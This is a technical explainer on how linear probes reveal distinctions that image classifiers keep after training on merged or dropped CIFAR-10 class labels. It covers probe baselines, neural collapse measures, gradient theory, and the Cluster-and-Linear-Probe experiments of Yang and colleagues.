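# Linear probes and the distinctions that training labels merge or omit in image classifiers

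## Merged labels, dropped classes and linear probes

CIFAR-10 is a public dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers use it to train image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return a score for each label on a fixed list. These labels can differ from the ten original classes. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) replaced each class number, from 0 to 9, with its remainder after division by five, so airplanes (0) and dogs (5) received the same label. Automobiles were merged with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. The numbering has no meaning, so the pairs are effectively random.

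A network trained on these five coarse labels has five outputs. For a photograph of a dog, its best possible answer is "airplane or dog", which doesn't distinguish between the two. But the intermediate values the network computes before its output may still differ between airplanes and dogs. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe.

### Hidden layers, the head and the probe

A deep classifier is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The layers between the pixels and the output are called hidden layers, and the last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the penultimate layer produces a list h of 512 numbers for each photograph. The head, which is the network's last linear layer, turns h into class scores by computing Wh + b, where W has one row of weights for each training label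 (five rows after the merging described above) and b has one constant for each label. The network's prediction is the label with the highest score.

A linear probe is another classifier of the same simple kind, fitted afterwards to the values of a hidden layer:

p = softmax(Vh + c)

V has one row for each of the ten original classes and c has ten constants, so a probe on the penultimate layer amounts to a replacement head with more rows. The softmax function turns the ten scores z into positive numbers that sum to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Fitting the probe changes only V and c, and the network stays frozen. "Dog" scores higher than "airplane" when (v_dog − v_airplane)·h + (c_dog − c_airplane) is positive. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary in a 512-dimensional space, and the probe can separate the two classes if most dogs lie on one side of such a boundary and most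 airplanes on the other.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to monitor networks layer by layer. On ResNet-50, a deep network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, the probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. Alain and Bengio also used probes to find faults. In one test, they built a needlessly deep network of 128 layers to classify handwritten digits and added a shortcut connection that bypassed the first half. The shortcut made the network trainable, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, which the training loss would not have revealed.

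In those experiments, the probe and the network used the same labels. Alain and Bengio noted that a probe could also use different labels to test whether a layer contains information about any factor a researcher chooses. The studies of merged and dropped classes use this approach.

A linear probe measures only the information that a linear rule can extract from a layer. No layer can contain more information about the original class than the layer before it (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so the raw pixels already contain whatever information the later layers do. Probes on pixels still do badly because no weighted sum of pixel values separates the classes well. High probe accuracy therefore shows that a distinction exists in a form that a linear rule can extract, but low accuracy doesn't show that the distinction is absent. Alain and Bengio considered probes with several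 layers, which could extract more, but thought them premature. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, a guarantee that probes with several layers lack.

### Fitting and testing a probe

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the network on the altered data, with merged labels or without the dropped class, and then fix its weights.
2. Choose a hidden layer, run the training photographs through the network and store that layer's values for each one. Alain and Bengio processed about 100 images a second when they ran ResNet-50 itself and about 6,000 a second when they read stored values from disk, so storage pays off when fitting takes many passes.
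3. Attach to each stored list the original class of its photograph, including any class that the network's own training merged or left out.
4. Adjust V and c to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(true class) over the training photographs.
5. Run held-out photographs through the same frozen network, take the class with the highest p for each, and count the share that is correct. That share is the probe accuracy.

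Studies differ in how they fit their probes. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used ten passes of gradient descent over the full dataset with its original labels. *Hypernym Bias* (2025), a study of how class hierarchies emerge during training, used two methods. The first trained probes alongside the network and blocked their gradients so that they could not influence it. This method uses every training image, but the probes have to adapt to weights that keep changing. The second recorded the network's activations for a few examples per class at a chosen point in training, then fitted the probe to them by regularised least squares or logistic regression.

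The last step needs held-out photographs because a linear rule with enough inputs can fit almost any labels, even random ones. The early layers of Inception v3, another ImageNet network, produce up to a few million values per image, and Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 of them for each probe. Overfitting is less of a problem at the penultimate layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where a probe has 512 inputs and 50,000 training photographs.

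### Merging, dropping and leaving an attribute unlabelled

Merging keeps every photograph and removes part of its label. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) makes explicit which part of the training signal disappears. The loss of a network trained on the original classes splits into the loss on the coarse labels and an intra-class term, which counts errors within a coarse label. For one photograph of a dog the split is

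−log p(dog) = −log[p(airplane) + p(dog)] − log( p(dog) / [p(airplane) + p(dog)] )

The coarse term, with the sum inside the brackets, is small when the network places the photograph in the right pair. The intra-class term, with the fraction, is small only if the network also picks the right member of the pair. Training on merged labels minimises only the coarse term, so separating dogs from airplanes does not reduce the training loss. Neural collapse, the tendency of images with the same training label to converge to one point in the penultimate layer, also tends to reduce that separation.

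Dropping a class removes its photographs from the training data. If dogs are dropped from a ten-class dataset, the network sees no dogs under any label during training, so whatever sets dogs apart in its hidden layers has to come from features that serve the other nine classes, the network's architecture or its random starting weights. Most of the evidence on dropped classes comes from research on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained network. The standard of comparison in that field is the retrained reference, a network trained from the start without the dropped class. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to such networks on the full dataset, including the dropped class.

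An attribute such as colour can also be present in every image and never appear in a label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images that combined an uncorrelated shape, texture and colour, and trained networks to classify one of the three. They froze each network and fitted a linear layer with a softmax to classify the other two. Each attribute had seven values, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. A companion dataset, in which small copies of one letter formed the outline of a large letter, had 23 values per attribute and a chance accuracy of 4.3%. The linear layers decoded the unlabelled attributes above chance, but less accurately than from the same network before training.

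Every colour in this design occurs with every shape, so the shape label does not help predict the colour. A coarse label does help predict the original class. For example, "airplane or dog" excludes eight of the ten original classes, which raises the accuracy expected by chance.

### Comparing the probe with the output

Suppose that the network with five merged pairs returns the right coarse label for 95% of the test photographs. To turn a coarse answer into an original class, one has to choose within the pair, and the output gives no help with the choice. If k equally common classes share each coarse label, a random choice is right once in k times:

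original-class accuracy = coarse accuracy / k

For a coarse accuracy of 95% and k = 2, the result is 47.5%. Always naming the same member of each pair gives the same figure if the network does equally well on both members. CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, has 20 official coarse labels of five classes each, so a coarse accuracy of 95% there would give only 19%.

The 47.5% is also the right baseline for a ten-way probe on this network. If a layer separates the five pairs but not the members of each pair, such as airplanes and dogs, a probe on it would still score about 47.5%. Comparing the probe with 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, would credit it with 37.5 points that come from the coarse labels. If the probe finds the right pair as often as the head does, an accuracy of 60% means that it picks the right member in 60/95, or 63%, of those cases, compared with 50%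 by chance. An accuracy of 90% means that it picks the right member in nearly 95% of them.

A two-way probe leaves out the coarse task and measures only how well airplanes can be separated from dogs. The researcher fits and tests it on those two classes alone, so chance is 50% and every error confuses one with the other. The ten-way probe must also separate dogs from cats and airplanes from ships, and it can fail there for reasons unrelated to the merging. Its advantage is that it uses the same labels as the full-label reference, which is the same architecture trained on all ten classes.

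| Measurement on balanced CIFAR-10 classes | Score with no information about the distinction |
|---|---|
| Ten-way choice, entirely at random | 10% |
| Ten-way choice, right pair in 95% of cases, random within the pair | 47.5% |
| Two-way probe on one merged pair | 50% |
| "Dog or not" over all ten classes, always answering "not" | 90% |
| Output accuracy on a dropped class | 0% |

The last row needs care because a dropped class scores 0% at the output by construction. The head either has no score for it or has one that training never rewarded. The gap between probe and output therefore equals the probe accuracy, so a probe that is right even once will produce a gap. Dividing by k gives the floor for merged classes, but no formula gives it for a dropped class. The researcher has to measure it, for instance with a probe on the same architecture with random weights.

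Another difficulty with both merged and dropped classes is that the probe is trained on labels the network never received. On CIFAR-10, a probe for a dropped class is given 5,000 photographs marked "dog", while the network was given none. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, raise this objection to much of the unlearning literature, since labelled examples may allow a classifier to construct a new decision region for the class even where little structure remains. Their own test refits the head on synthetic vectors instead of real photographs. For merged classes, Yang and colleagues fitted one probe with the true labels and another with labels that a clustering algorithm recovered from the network's own hidden values. The ordinary probe is still useful, but part of any gap between its accuracy and the output accuracy comes from the extra labels, so it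 is better to compare the probe with the full-label reference than with the network's own head.

The score for a single class can mislead even when the floor is right. A probe that answered "dog" to every photograph would be correct on all the dogs and on nothing else. A milder bias of this kind may explain an odd result from Gao and colleagues. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 without one class, and a probe on that network then recognised 85.2% of the class's photographs, against 75.0% for a probe on a network trained with the class. The gain amounts to only about ten photographs, because each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test photographs. On the 99 kept classes, the first network's own head scored 76.0% and the probe scored 74.1%, a loss of roughly 190 photographs out of 9,900. The probe presumably assigned some of those to the dropped class, which the head could not predict.

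The opposite error is to take a low score on the forgotten class as evidence of selective removal. Yong and colleagues applied an unlearning method called UNSIR, which damages a network's weights with noise and then repairs them. A probe then recovered the forgotten class at 54.2%, fairly close to the 45.1% for the retrained reference. But UNSIR had badly damaged the representation of all the classes, and the probe reached only 23.9% on the kept classes, compared with 98.3% in the reference.

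Some classes are also harder to recognise than others, even when the network is trained on them. Dehghani and colleagues trained Swin-T, an image transformer, on CIFAR-10 with each class left out in turn. Probe accuracy on the dropped class ranged from 46.6% for cats to 78.8% for automobiles. The same architecture trained on all ten classes recognised 64.0% of cats and 90.9% of automobiles. The probe scores are 17 points lower than this for cats and 12 points lower for automobiles, so most of the 32-point gap between the two probe scores reflects the difficulty of recognising cats.

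## Theory: what training does to a distinction the labels do not reward

When dogs and airplanes share a label, separating them doesn't reduce the loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine whether a probe can separate them. That depends on how training changes the hidden values, which depends on the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each hidden value.

### The gradient at the penultimate layer

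Take one photograph with coarse label k and hidden list h. With the head's scores z = Wh + b and probabilities p = softmax(z), the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_k = −z_k + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of L with respect to the score zⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, where y is a list with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere. Since z depends on h through W, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y) = Σⱼ pⱼ(wⱼ − w_k)

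where wⱼ is row j of W. The second form follows because the probabilities sum to one. A step against this gradient moves h towards the row for the correct label and away from the rows of labels that still have some probability.

The gradient at the penultimate layer is a weighted sum of differences between the head's rows. Five rows have at most four independent differences, so in a 512-dimensional layer the gradient is zero in at least 508 independent directions.

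The formula does not include the original class. If photographs of a dog and an airplane have the same predicted probabilities, they have the same gradient, and a direct step on h would leave the difference between them unchanged. If their predictions differ, the photograph with the less confident prediction usually has the larger gradient. The loss can therefore move merged classes closer together, but only along the four directions that affect the output.

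The push also fades, disappearing only as the loss approaches zero. Its length is at most (1 − p_k) times the largest distance between w_k and another row, so at p_k = 0.999 it is at most a thousandth of that distance. Perfect training accuracy isn't enough to make the push disappear, because a photograph with p_k = 0.6 is already classified correctly but still has a substantial gradient.

Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić (2024) made a closely related argument in *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them*. Their method, FALCON, trains a classifier with one output per fine class when only coarse labels are available. It adds up the fine probabilities under each coarse label and computes the loss on the sums. The slope of that loss is the same for every fine class under the correct coarse label, so they concluded that the coarse loss separates only fine classes with different coarse labels. They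 added terms that favour confident predictions and similar predictions for neighbouring images. But their argument concerns the classifier's outputs, and a hidden layer can still separate classes that the outputs confuse. FALCON needs some such structure, because agreement between neighbours helps only if neighbouring images tend to belong to the same fine class.

### Directions that cannot change the output

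Suppose two hidden lists are h and h + u, where Wu = 0. Then W(h + u) + b = Wh + b, so the network gives both lists the same scores. A probe with weights V can still separate them if Vu is not zero. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the count is 508 directions rather than 507.

Dogs and airplanes can therefore be far apart in the penultimate layer while the network gives exactly the same answers for both. Finding such a difference with a probe is no evidence that the network uses it. Testing that requires intervening on the hidden values.

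So far the argument treats h as if training moved it directly. In reality training changes weights, and many photographs share them. Ignore nonlinearities for a moment and write h = Ug, where g is the list from the layer below and U is a weight matrix. One gradient step changes h in two ways:

Δh = (ΔU)g + U(Δg)

For a single photograph, ΔU is −η(∂L/∂h)gᵀ, where η is the learning rate. The first term therefore moves h only along the directions the head uses. The second term is not limited to those directions, because U starts with random weights and so carries any change in the earlier layers into all 512 directions. If the earlier layers develop features for wings and for fur because the coarse task requires both, those features also reach parts of the penultimate layer that have no effect on the output.

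Equal gradients at h also lead to unequal changes in earlier layers. The update to a layer's weights is the gradient at its output multiplied by its input, and photographs of dogs and airplanes produce different inputs. The same gradient at h can therefore strengthen a fur detector when the photograph shows a dog and a wing detector when it shows an airplane.

Weight decay works in the opposite direction, shrinking every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay rate. Once the head has settled, the loss puts no direct gradient on uᵀU, the weights that feed a direction u outside the head's span, so each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005. If the learning rate stayed constant, those weights would fall to 37% of their size after 20,000 steps.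 A falling learning rate slows the shrinkage, and batch normalisation, which rescales hidden values to a fixed spread, can cancel part of its effect.

This kind of shrinkage reduces the gap between dogs and airplanes along u and the scatter within each class by the same factor, because both pass through the same weights. The classes move closer together but overlap no more than before.

### Neural collapse and its measure

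Neural collapse seems to leave no room for any of this. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 as a set of regularities that appear when training continues beyond zero training error. While images with the same label converge to their mean, the label means become equally long and equally spaced. The usual measure of the convergence is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where C is the number of labels and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two matrices are

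Σ_W = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ_c)(hᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = (1/C) Σ_c (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Here μ_c is the mean of the n_c images with label c, i runs over those images, and μ_G is the mean of all images. Σ_W measures the scatter of images around their label's mean, and Σ_B measures how far apart the label means are. Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts it in the directions where the label means differ and is zero in all others. On merged data, c runs over the coarse labels, so the gap between dogs and airplanes counts as scatter within a label.

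Theorists have explained neural collapse mainly with models that treat features as free variables, as if training could place each image's hidden list anywhere it liked. A short calculation shows what such a model predicts. Add a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² to the loss of each image and hold the head fixed. The total is a strictly convex function of h, so it has exactly one minimum, where

Wᵀ(p − y) + λh = 0, or h = Wᵀ(y − p)/λ

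The solution depends only on the label. Dogs and airplanes share a label, so they get the same feature vector h, and a probe trained to tell them apart scores 50%. The component of h outside the span of the head's weights is zero. Without the penalty, the loss does not determine that component, so adding even a tiny penalty completely changes the predicted probe accuracy.

Yang and colleagues object that the images play no part in these models, since the loss is the same function whatever the images contain. Such a model therefore cannot predict any difference between merging airplanes with dogs and merging two random halves of one class. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks trained on random labels also collapse, which is some evidence for the models. But a real network has to compute h from pixels with shared weights, so it may stop well short of the optimum found by treating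 h as a free variable.

Collapse on training images also does not necessarily extend to the held-out images used to test a probe. Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that it extended to test images and to new classes, but Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found in 2022 that it occurred only on the training set.

### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses invented numbers. A penultimate layer has two coordinates, and the images come from three original classes, A, B and C. The hidden values of A have mean (2, 0.5), those of B (2, −0.5) and those of C (−2, 0), with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. A and B share a label, and C has as many images as A and B together.

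The head needs only coordinate 1. Its boundary at zero lies 20 standard deviations from every mean, so it makes practically no errors on the coarse labels, but its output contains no information that separates A from B. A probe that uses coordinate 2 also has its boundary at zero, five standard deviations from each mean. Because the coordinate is normally distributed, the probe misclassifies about 3 in 10 million examples.

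The label means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which gives Σ_B = diag(4, 0) and Σ_B⁺ = diag(1/4, 0). The scatter around the label means is Σ_W = diag(0.01, 0.135), where the second entry is large because it includes the gap between A and B. The zero in Σ_B⁺ removes that entry:

NC1 = ½ × 0.01/4 = 0.00125

The value would be the same if A and B were a thousand times further apart in coordinate 2. In a network with five labels and 512 feature dimensions, Σ_B⁺ is nonzero in at most four directions, so NC1 can approach zero while merged classes stay widely separated in the other 508.

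Weight decay might shrink coordinate 2 a hundredfold. The gap between the means would then fall from 1 to 0.01, and the noise in that coordinate from 0.1 to 0.001. Each mean would still be five standard deviations from the boundary, so the best probe would be exactly as accurate as before. If the gap shrank but the noise stayed at 0.1, each mean would be 0.05 standard deviations from the boundary, and the best probe would be right 52% of the time.

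| Case | Gap in coordinate 2 | Noise in coordinate 2 | NC1 | Distance ratio | Best two-way probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 0.00125 | 26 | 99.99997% |
| Gap and noise shrink | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00125 | 1.005 | 99.99997% |
| Only the gap shrinks | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00125 | 1.0025 | 52% |

Yang and colleagues used the distance ratio in their synthetic experiments. It divides the average squared distance between A and B by the average squared distance within each of them, and they took a value near 1 as a sign of no structure. The last two rows show that this interpretation can be wrong, because noise in coordinate 1 dominates both averages and hides a gap that a linear rule could use to separate A from B almost perfectly.

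A probe still has to find that rule. The ideal logistic weight on coordinate 2 is the gap divided by the noise variance, which is 100 in the first row and 10,000 in the second. A weight a hundred times larger makes the squared-weight penalty ten thousand times larger. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate also needs about ten thousand times as many steps, because each step is a hundred times smaller and the weight has to move a hundred times as far.

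Under very strong regularisation, the probe's weights become proportional to the difference between the two classes' sample means. With 5,000 photographs per class, as in CIFAR-10, chance typically makes the means differ by about 0.002 in coordinate 1. That difference is negligible when the gap is 1, but when the gap is 0.01 it gives coordinate 1 enough weight for its noise to reduce accuracy to about 60%. In this example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting would solve the problem. In a real layer, the weak direction usually runs across many coordinates, so the researcher would have to rescale along directions of variation instead. A low score from a regularised or briefly trained probe can therefore mean that the distinction has become small, even if it is still cleanly separable.

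### A proof that merged clusters can separate

Yang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that training can produce the gap between A and B that the example assumes. Their Theorem 7.1 concerns data from four normally distributed clusters in d dimensions. The cluster means are at right angles to one another and have length τ, and the noise has variance κ² in each coordinate. Each cluster supplies a quarter of the n training samples. Clusters 1 and 2 have label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have label −1.

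The network has one hidden layer of m neurons, which start with random normal weights of standard deviation ω. Its output is the plain sum of the neurons' values, so the head's weights are all one and never change. The activation function is z³/3 for z between −1 and 1 and a straight line beyond. Gradient descent minimises the loss −yf/2, where f is the output and y the label. With c = 8κ√d/τ, which compares the typical length of the noise with the length of the means, the theorem requires

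- n^(1/2) d^(−1/4) ≪ c ≪ n^(1/2) d^(−1/6)
- n ≪ d^(1/3)
- d^(−1/4) n^(1/2) / c ≪ τω ≪ (log m)^(−1/2)

where ≪ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to zero as the problem grows. It also requires a sufficiently small learning rate η and a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηωτ³). Then, with high probability, any two samples x₁ and x₂ from cluster 1 and any sample x₃ from cluster 2 satisfy

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₃)‖

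By symmetry the same holds for clusters 3 and 4. The hidden layer therefore forms two tight, well-separated groups under a single label.

This happens even though every sample with label +1 has the same gradient at the hidden layer, −½ for each neuron. The separation comes from the weight update, which multiplies that gradient by the slope of the activation, z², and by the input. The samples to which a neuron already responds strongly therefore influence its weights most. All n/4 samples in a cluster push the weights along the cluster's mean, while only one sample pushes them along its own noise, so the response to the mean grows faster.

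If a neuron starts with a positive response to cluster 1 and a negative response to cluster 2, training enlarges the positive response and moves the negative one towards zero. The proof requires only that an eighth of the neurons start this way. The distinction is thus already present in the random starting weights, and training on the coarse labels amplifies it.

The theorem covers only a short, early part of training. In the proof, every neuron stays in the cubic part of its activation function, so the outputs are still small, and the number of steps is limited. The loss has a constant slope, so its gradient does not shrink the way the cross-entropy gradient does, and there is no weight decay. The theorem does not cover the much later phase in which neural collapse occurs.

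The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values, the cube root of which is about 14.5, so the theorem would apply only to far fewer than 15 training samples. Yang and colleagues give one set of scalings that meets the conditions: κ = 1, τ = d^0.52, ω = d^(−0.53), m = log d and n = d^0.32. The explicit version in their appendix also requires c to be at most 1/8, which these scalings satisfy only when d exceeds 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The result is best taken as an account of a mechanism. It compares distances between training samples and gives no bound on a probe's accuracy on held-out data.

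Their synthetic experiments used more realistic sizes. They drew 500 samples from each of eight clusters in 512 dimensions, merged the clusters in pairs, trained a two-layer network for 1,000 steps and averaged over ten runs. The distance ratio rose with the input dimension and the number of hidden neurons. Weight decay did not affect the ratio. This would be expected if decay shrinks the gap and the scatter together, but 1,000 steps may also have been too few to show an effect. The hidden layer separated two merged clusters less when their means were close together.

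### Contrastive training and the smallest solution

Another theoretical analysis from the same year points the other way. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar hidden lists (embeddings) to images with the same label and dissimilar ones to other images, without a classification head. In their version the loss is

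L = −2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

where E is an average over training examples, x⁺ has the same label as x, and x⁻ is any example.

Each input is a sum of features at right angles to one another, plus noise. In the paper's illustration, feature v₁ distinguishes dogs from cats, as the labels do. Feature v₂ distinguishes fluffy animals from others, a distinction missing from the labels, and further features describe the background. The model is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, so the length of Wv₂ measures how strongly fluffiness affects the embedding. The number of dimensions must be much larger than the square of the number of augmented training examples, which are slightly altered copies of the originals.

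Every solution that minimises this loss gives all training images with the same label the same embedding, but the solutions differ on new images. Xue and colleagues proved that at least one solution has a substantial Wv₂, which lets a linear classifier predict fluffiness almost perfectly. This is possible because the training data cover only some of the many dimensions, and the loss does not constrain W in the remaining directions. Noise in the data tilts those directions so that they overlap slightly with v₂. A solution can therefore use large weights there to respond to fluffiness without changing any training embedding.

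The solution with the smallest weights has no such component. If fluffy and non-fluffy animals average out to zero along v₂, Wv₂ is exactly zero and every linear classifier performs at chance. Otherwise, the size of Wv₂ is at most proportional to the noise level divided by the square root of the number of augmented examples. Xue and colleagues consider this an equally severe collapse in practice. The worked example suggests some caution, because a small response may still be readable if the noise in the same direction is even smaller.

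The two solutions look the same on the training set, so measures such as NC1 can't be used to distinguish them when computed on training images. The solution a network ends up near depends on the training algorithm. Xue and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training if that feature has a large enough average. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, all four combinations of label and subclass were well separated at epoch 45, but the subclasses later merged within each label.

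The researchers saw a similar rise and fall in a ResNet-18 trained with a supervised contrastive loss on the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100. Linear classifiers for the 100 original classes improved for about 200 epochs and then got worse. The researchers conjecture, but did not prove, that gradient descent unlearns the subclasses because it favours simple solutions. Theorists still disagree about whether gradient descent prefers small weights or some other kind of simplicity in problems of this form.

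The collapse in the real network was also incomplete. Xue and colleagues report 26.1% accuracy on the 100 original classes after supervised contrastive training, compared with 20% for a classifier that always identifies the coarse label correctly and guesses among the original classes within it. The embeddings therefore still contained some information about the original classes.

These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, who trained with cross-entropy and still found the merged classes separated after 1,000 epochs. The loss functions differ, and so do the merged classes. The pairs in CIFAR-10 were effectively random, while the coarse labels of CIFAR-100 group similar things. Either difference could explain why the results differ. Weight decay favours small weights, so the minimum-norm theorem gives a reason to expect some loss of unlabelled distinctions in ordinary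 classifiers too, but the theorem applies to a linear model with a different loss.

### Adding the missing signal back

Another part of the loss can reward a distinction that the labels don't. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much weight that part needs. They combined the supervised contrastive loss, weighted by 1 − α, with a self-supervised loss, weighted by α, that treats every image as its own class. They criticised the analysis by Xue and colleagues for its strict assumptions about the data and for a version of the loss that practitioners rarely use. Their own analysis treats the embeddings as free vectors of length one, so it makes no assumptions about the data.

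With C labels, n images per label and a temperature T, a setting that controls how sharply the loss depends on similarity, the scatter within each label is above zero at the optimum if and only if

α > (Cn − 1 + E) / (Cn − n + nE), where E = exp(C / ((C − 1)T))

For ten labels and a large n, the threshold is 0.549 at T = 0.5 and 0.804 at T = 0.9. At the common setting T = 0.1, with 200 images per label, it is about 0.005, so half a percent of self-supervised loss is enough in theory. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the measured scatter closely followed the predicted values.

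Embeddings can scatter within a label without separating the original classes. At the optimum that Lee and colleagues describe, all pairs of images with the same label are equally similar. Two dogs are as far apart as a dog and an airplane with the same label, so the embeddings distinguish individual training images but don't group them by original class. This follows from the free-variable approach, in which the content of the images has no influence. Avoiding collapse makes it possible to separate dogs from airplanes, but the separation itself has to come from the network's inputs and architecture.

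Their experiments also show that the layer just below a nearly collapsed one can retain much of the information needed for other tasks. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a small network, called a projector, on top. They measured the scatter at the projector's output, then removed the projector and fitted linear probes to the layer beneath for 11 other classification tasks. Without a self-supervised loss, the average scatter was only 0.014 on a scale from zero to one, yet the probes averaged 68.0% accuracy. Weighting the supervised and self-supervised losses equally raised the scatter to 0.133 and accuracy to 69.1%. With the self-supervised loss alone, the scatter was 0.830 and accuracy fell to 63.1%. Moderate scatter gave the best accuracy, but only about one point more than near-collapse.

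Labels for the original classes supply the missing signal more directly, through the intra-class term that *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* separates from the coarse loss. For a photograph of a dog in a network with separate outputs for dogs and airplanes, the gradient of that term at the penultimate layer is

q(v_airplane − v_dog), where q = p(airplane) / [p(airplane) + p(dog)]

and v_airplane and v_dog are the corresponding rows of its head. This is the push that merging removes. It moves dogs and airplanes in opposite directions, and it continues until the network can tell them apart with confidence. The paper suggests, but does not test, a loss in which a factor β between zero and one multiplies the intra-class term. Merged training corresponds to β = 0 and full labelling to β = 1, so intermediate values would show how much of this push a network needs before a probe can find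 the distinction.

The same paper also gives a reason to expect the answer to depend on which classes share a label. It compares two ways of grouping cats, dogs, cars and trucks. If the labels are "animal" and "vehicle", the network can solve the task with features such as paws and wheels, without separating cats from dogs. If cats share a label with trucks and dogs with cars, no simple feature covers either label. The network then has to distinguish cats from dogs and trucks from cars, and the features it learns for this are likely to differ between cats and trucks as well. In the paper's experiments with small networks, training on the original classes never improved coarse accuracy for the first grouping and consistently improved it for the second. Those experiments measured outputs, so they support this account of hidden layers only indirectly.

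## Experiments that merge unrelated classes

In theory, merged classes can stay separate in the penultimate layer, but the theory doesn't predict how far apart they are after a real network has trained for a long time. Yang and colleagues measured this on Coarse CIFAR-10, their relabelled version of CIFAR-10, which merges the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog.

They trained ResNet-18 with initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and combined each with weight decay rates of 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. Six of the nine settings reached exactly zero training error. Two of the settings with the lowest learning rate ended with errors below 0.5%. The setting with the highest learning rate and the strongest decay never reached a low training error.

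The main results come from a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005. In that setting, the usual measures showed neural collapse onto the five coarse labels. NC1 fell towards zero, and the label means became almost equally spaced. Shuffling the class numbers before merging, so that different classes were paired, led to the same observations about the original classes.

### Distances between the original classes

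To look inside the collapsed clusters, Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the hidden lists of every two original classes i and j:

D_ij = (1 / nᵢnⱼ) Σᵤ Σᵥ ‖hᵤ − hᵥ‖²

Here u runs over the nᵢ photographs of class i and v over the nⱼ photographs of class j. For CIFAR-10, these averages form a ten-by-ten table, the class-distance matrix. If sᵢ is the average squared distance of class i's photographs from their mean μᵢ, each entry splits into three parts:

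D_ij = sᵢ + sⱼ + ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Each diagonal entry D_ii is therefore 2sᵢ, which measures only the scatter within class i. Subtracting the average of D_ii and D_jj from D_ij leaves the squared distance between the means of classes i and j.

A heatmap of the matrix, with small distances in dark colours, would show three equally dark lines if only the labels mattered. These would be the diagonal and two lines parallel to it, five places to either side, where the merged pairs lie. If only the content of the photographs mattered, only the diagonal would be dark.

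The real matrices fell between these extremes. Yang and colleagues show them after 20, 120, 240 and 350 epochs (passes through the training set). The diagonal darkened first, so photographs of the same original class gathered before the merged classes moved closer together. The other two lines appeared later, but the diagonal was still clearly darker at the end, when the training error was zero. The means of merged classes were therefore still some distance apart.

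They also ran the reverse experiment, randomly splitting each of the ten classes in two to make 20 labels. Nothing in the photographs separates the two halves of a class, and early in training the hidden lists formed ten groups rather than 20. The ten original classes were still visible at the end of training, though more faintly. *Hypernym Bias* describes a similar decay in ImageNet classifiers, where groups broader than the training labels remained visible in the class means until the final epoch. These groups seemed to disappear from plots of individual images, probably because such plots contain noise that averaging removes.

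Since the coarse labels gain influence over time, longer training might eventually erase the original classes. Yang and colleagues extended one run to 1,000 epochs, and the original classes were still distinguishable. They published a distance matrix and a plot of one merged pair for this run, but no probe accuracy, so we can't tell how much separation the classes had lost.

### The Cluster-and-Linear-Probe test

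Distances alone don't determine whether a linear rule can separate two classes, so Yang and colleagues devised the Cluster-and-Linear-Probe (CLP) test, a five-step attempt to recover the ten classes without using their labels for fitting.

1. Train the network on the five coarse labels and store the penultimate-layer values of the training photographs.
2. Reduce each stored list to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method that draws a map in which near neighbours stay close together.
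3. Within each coarse label, divide the points on the map into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Treat the ten clusters as class labels and fit a linear probe to the original hidden lists, not to the two map coordinates.
5. Run the probe on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, try every way of matching clusters to class names, and report the highest accuracy.

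t-SNE suits collapsed representations because it adjusts its scale around each point. It can reveal two groups inside a cluster that would look like a single dot in a plot of the whole layer. But it gives no coordinates for new photographs, so the procedure needs a probe to classify the test set. The probe may also correct some of the clustering errors, since scattered mistakes in its training labels partly cancel out.

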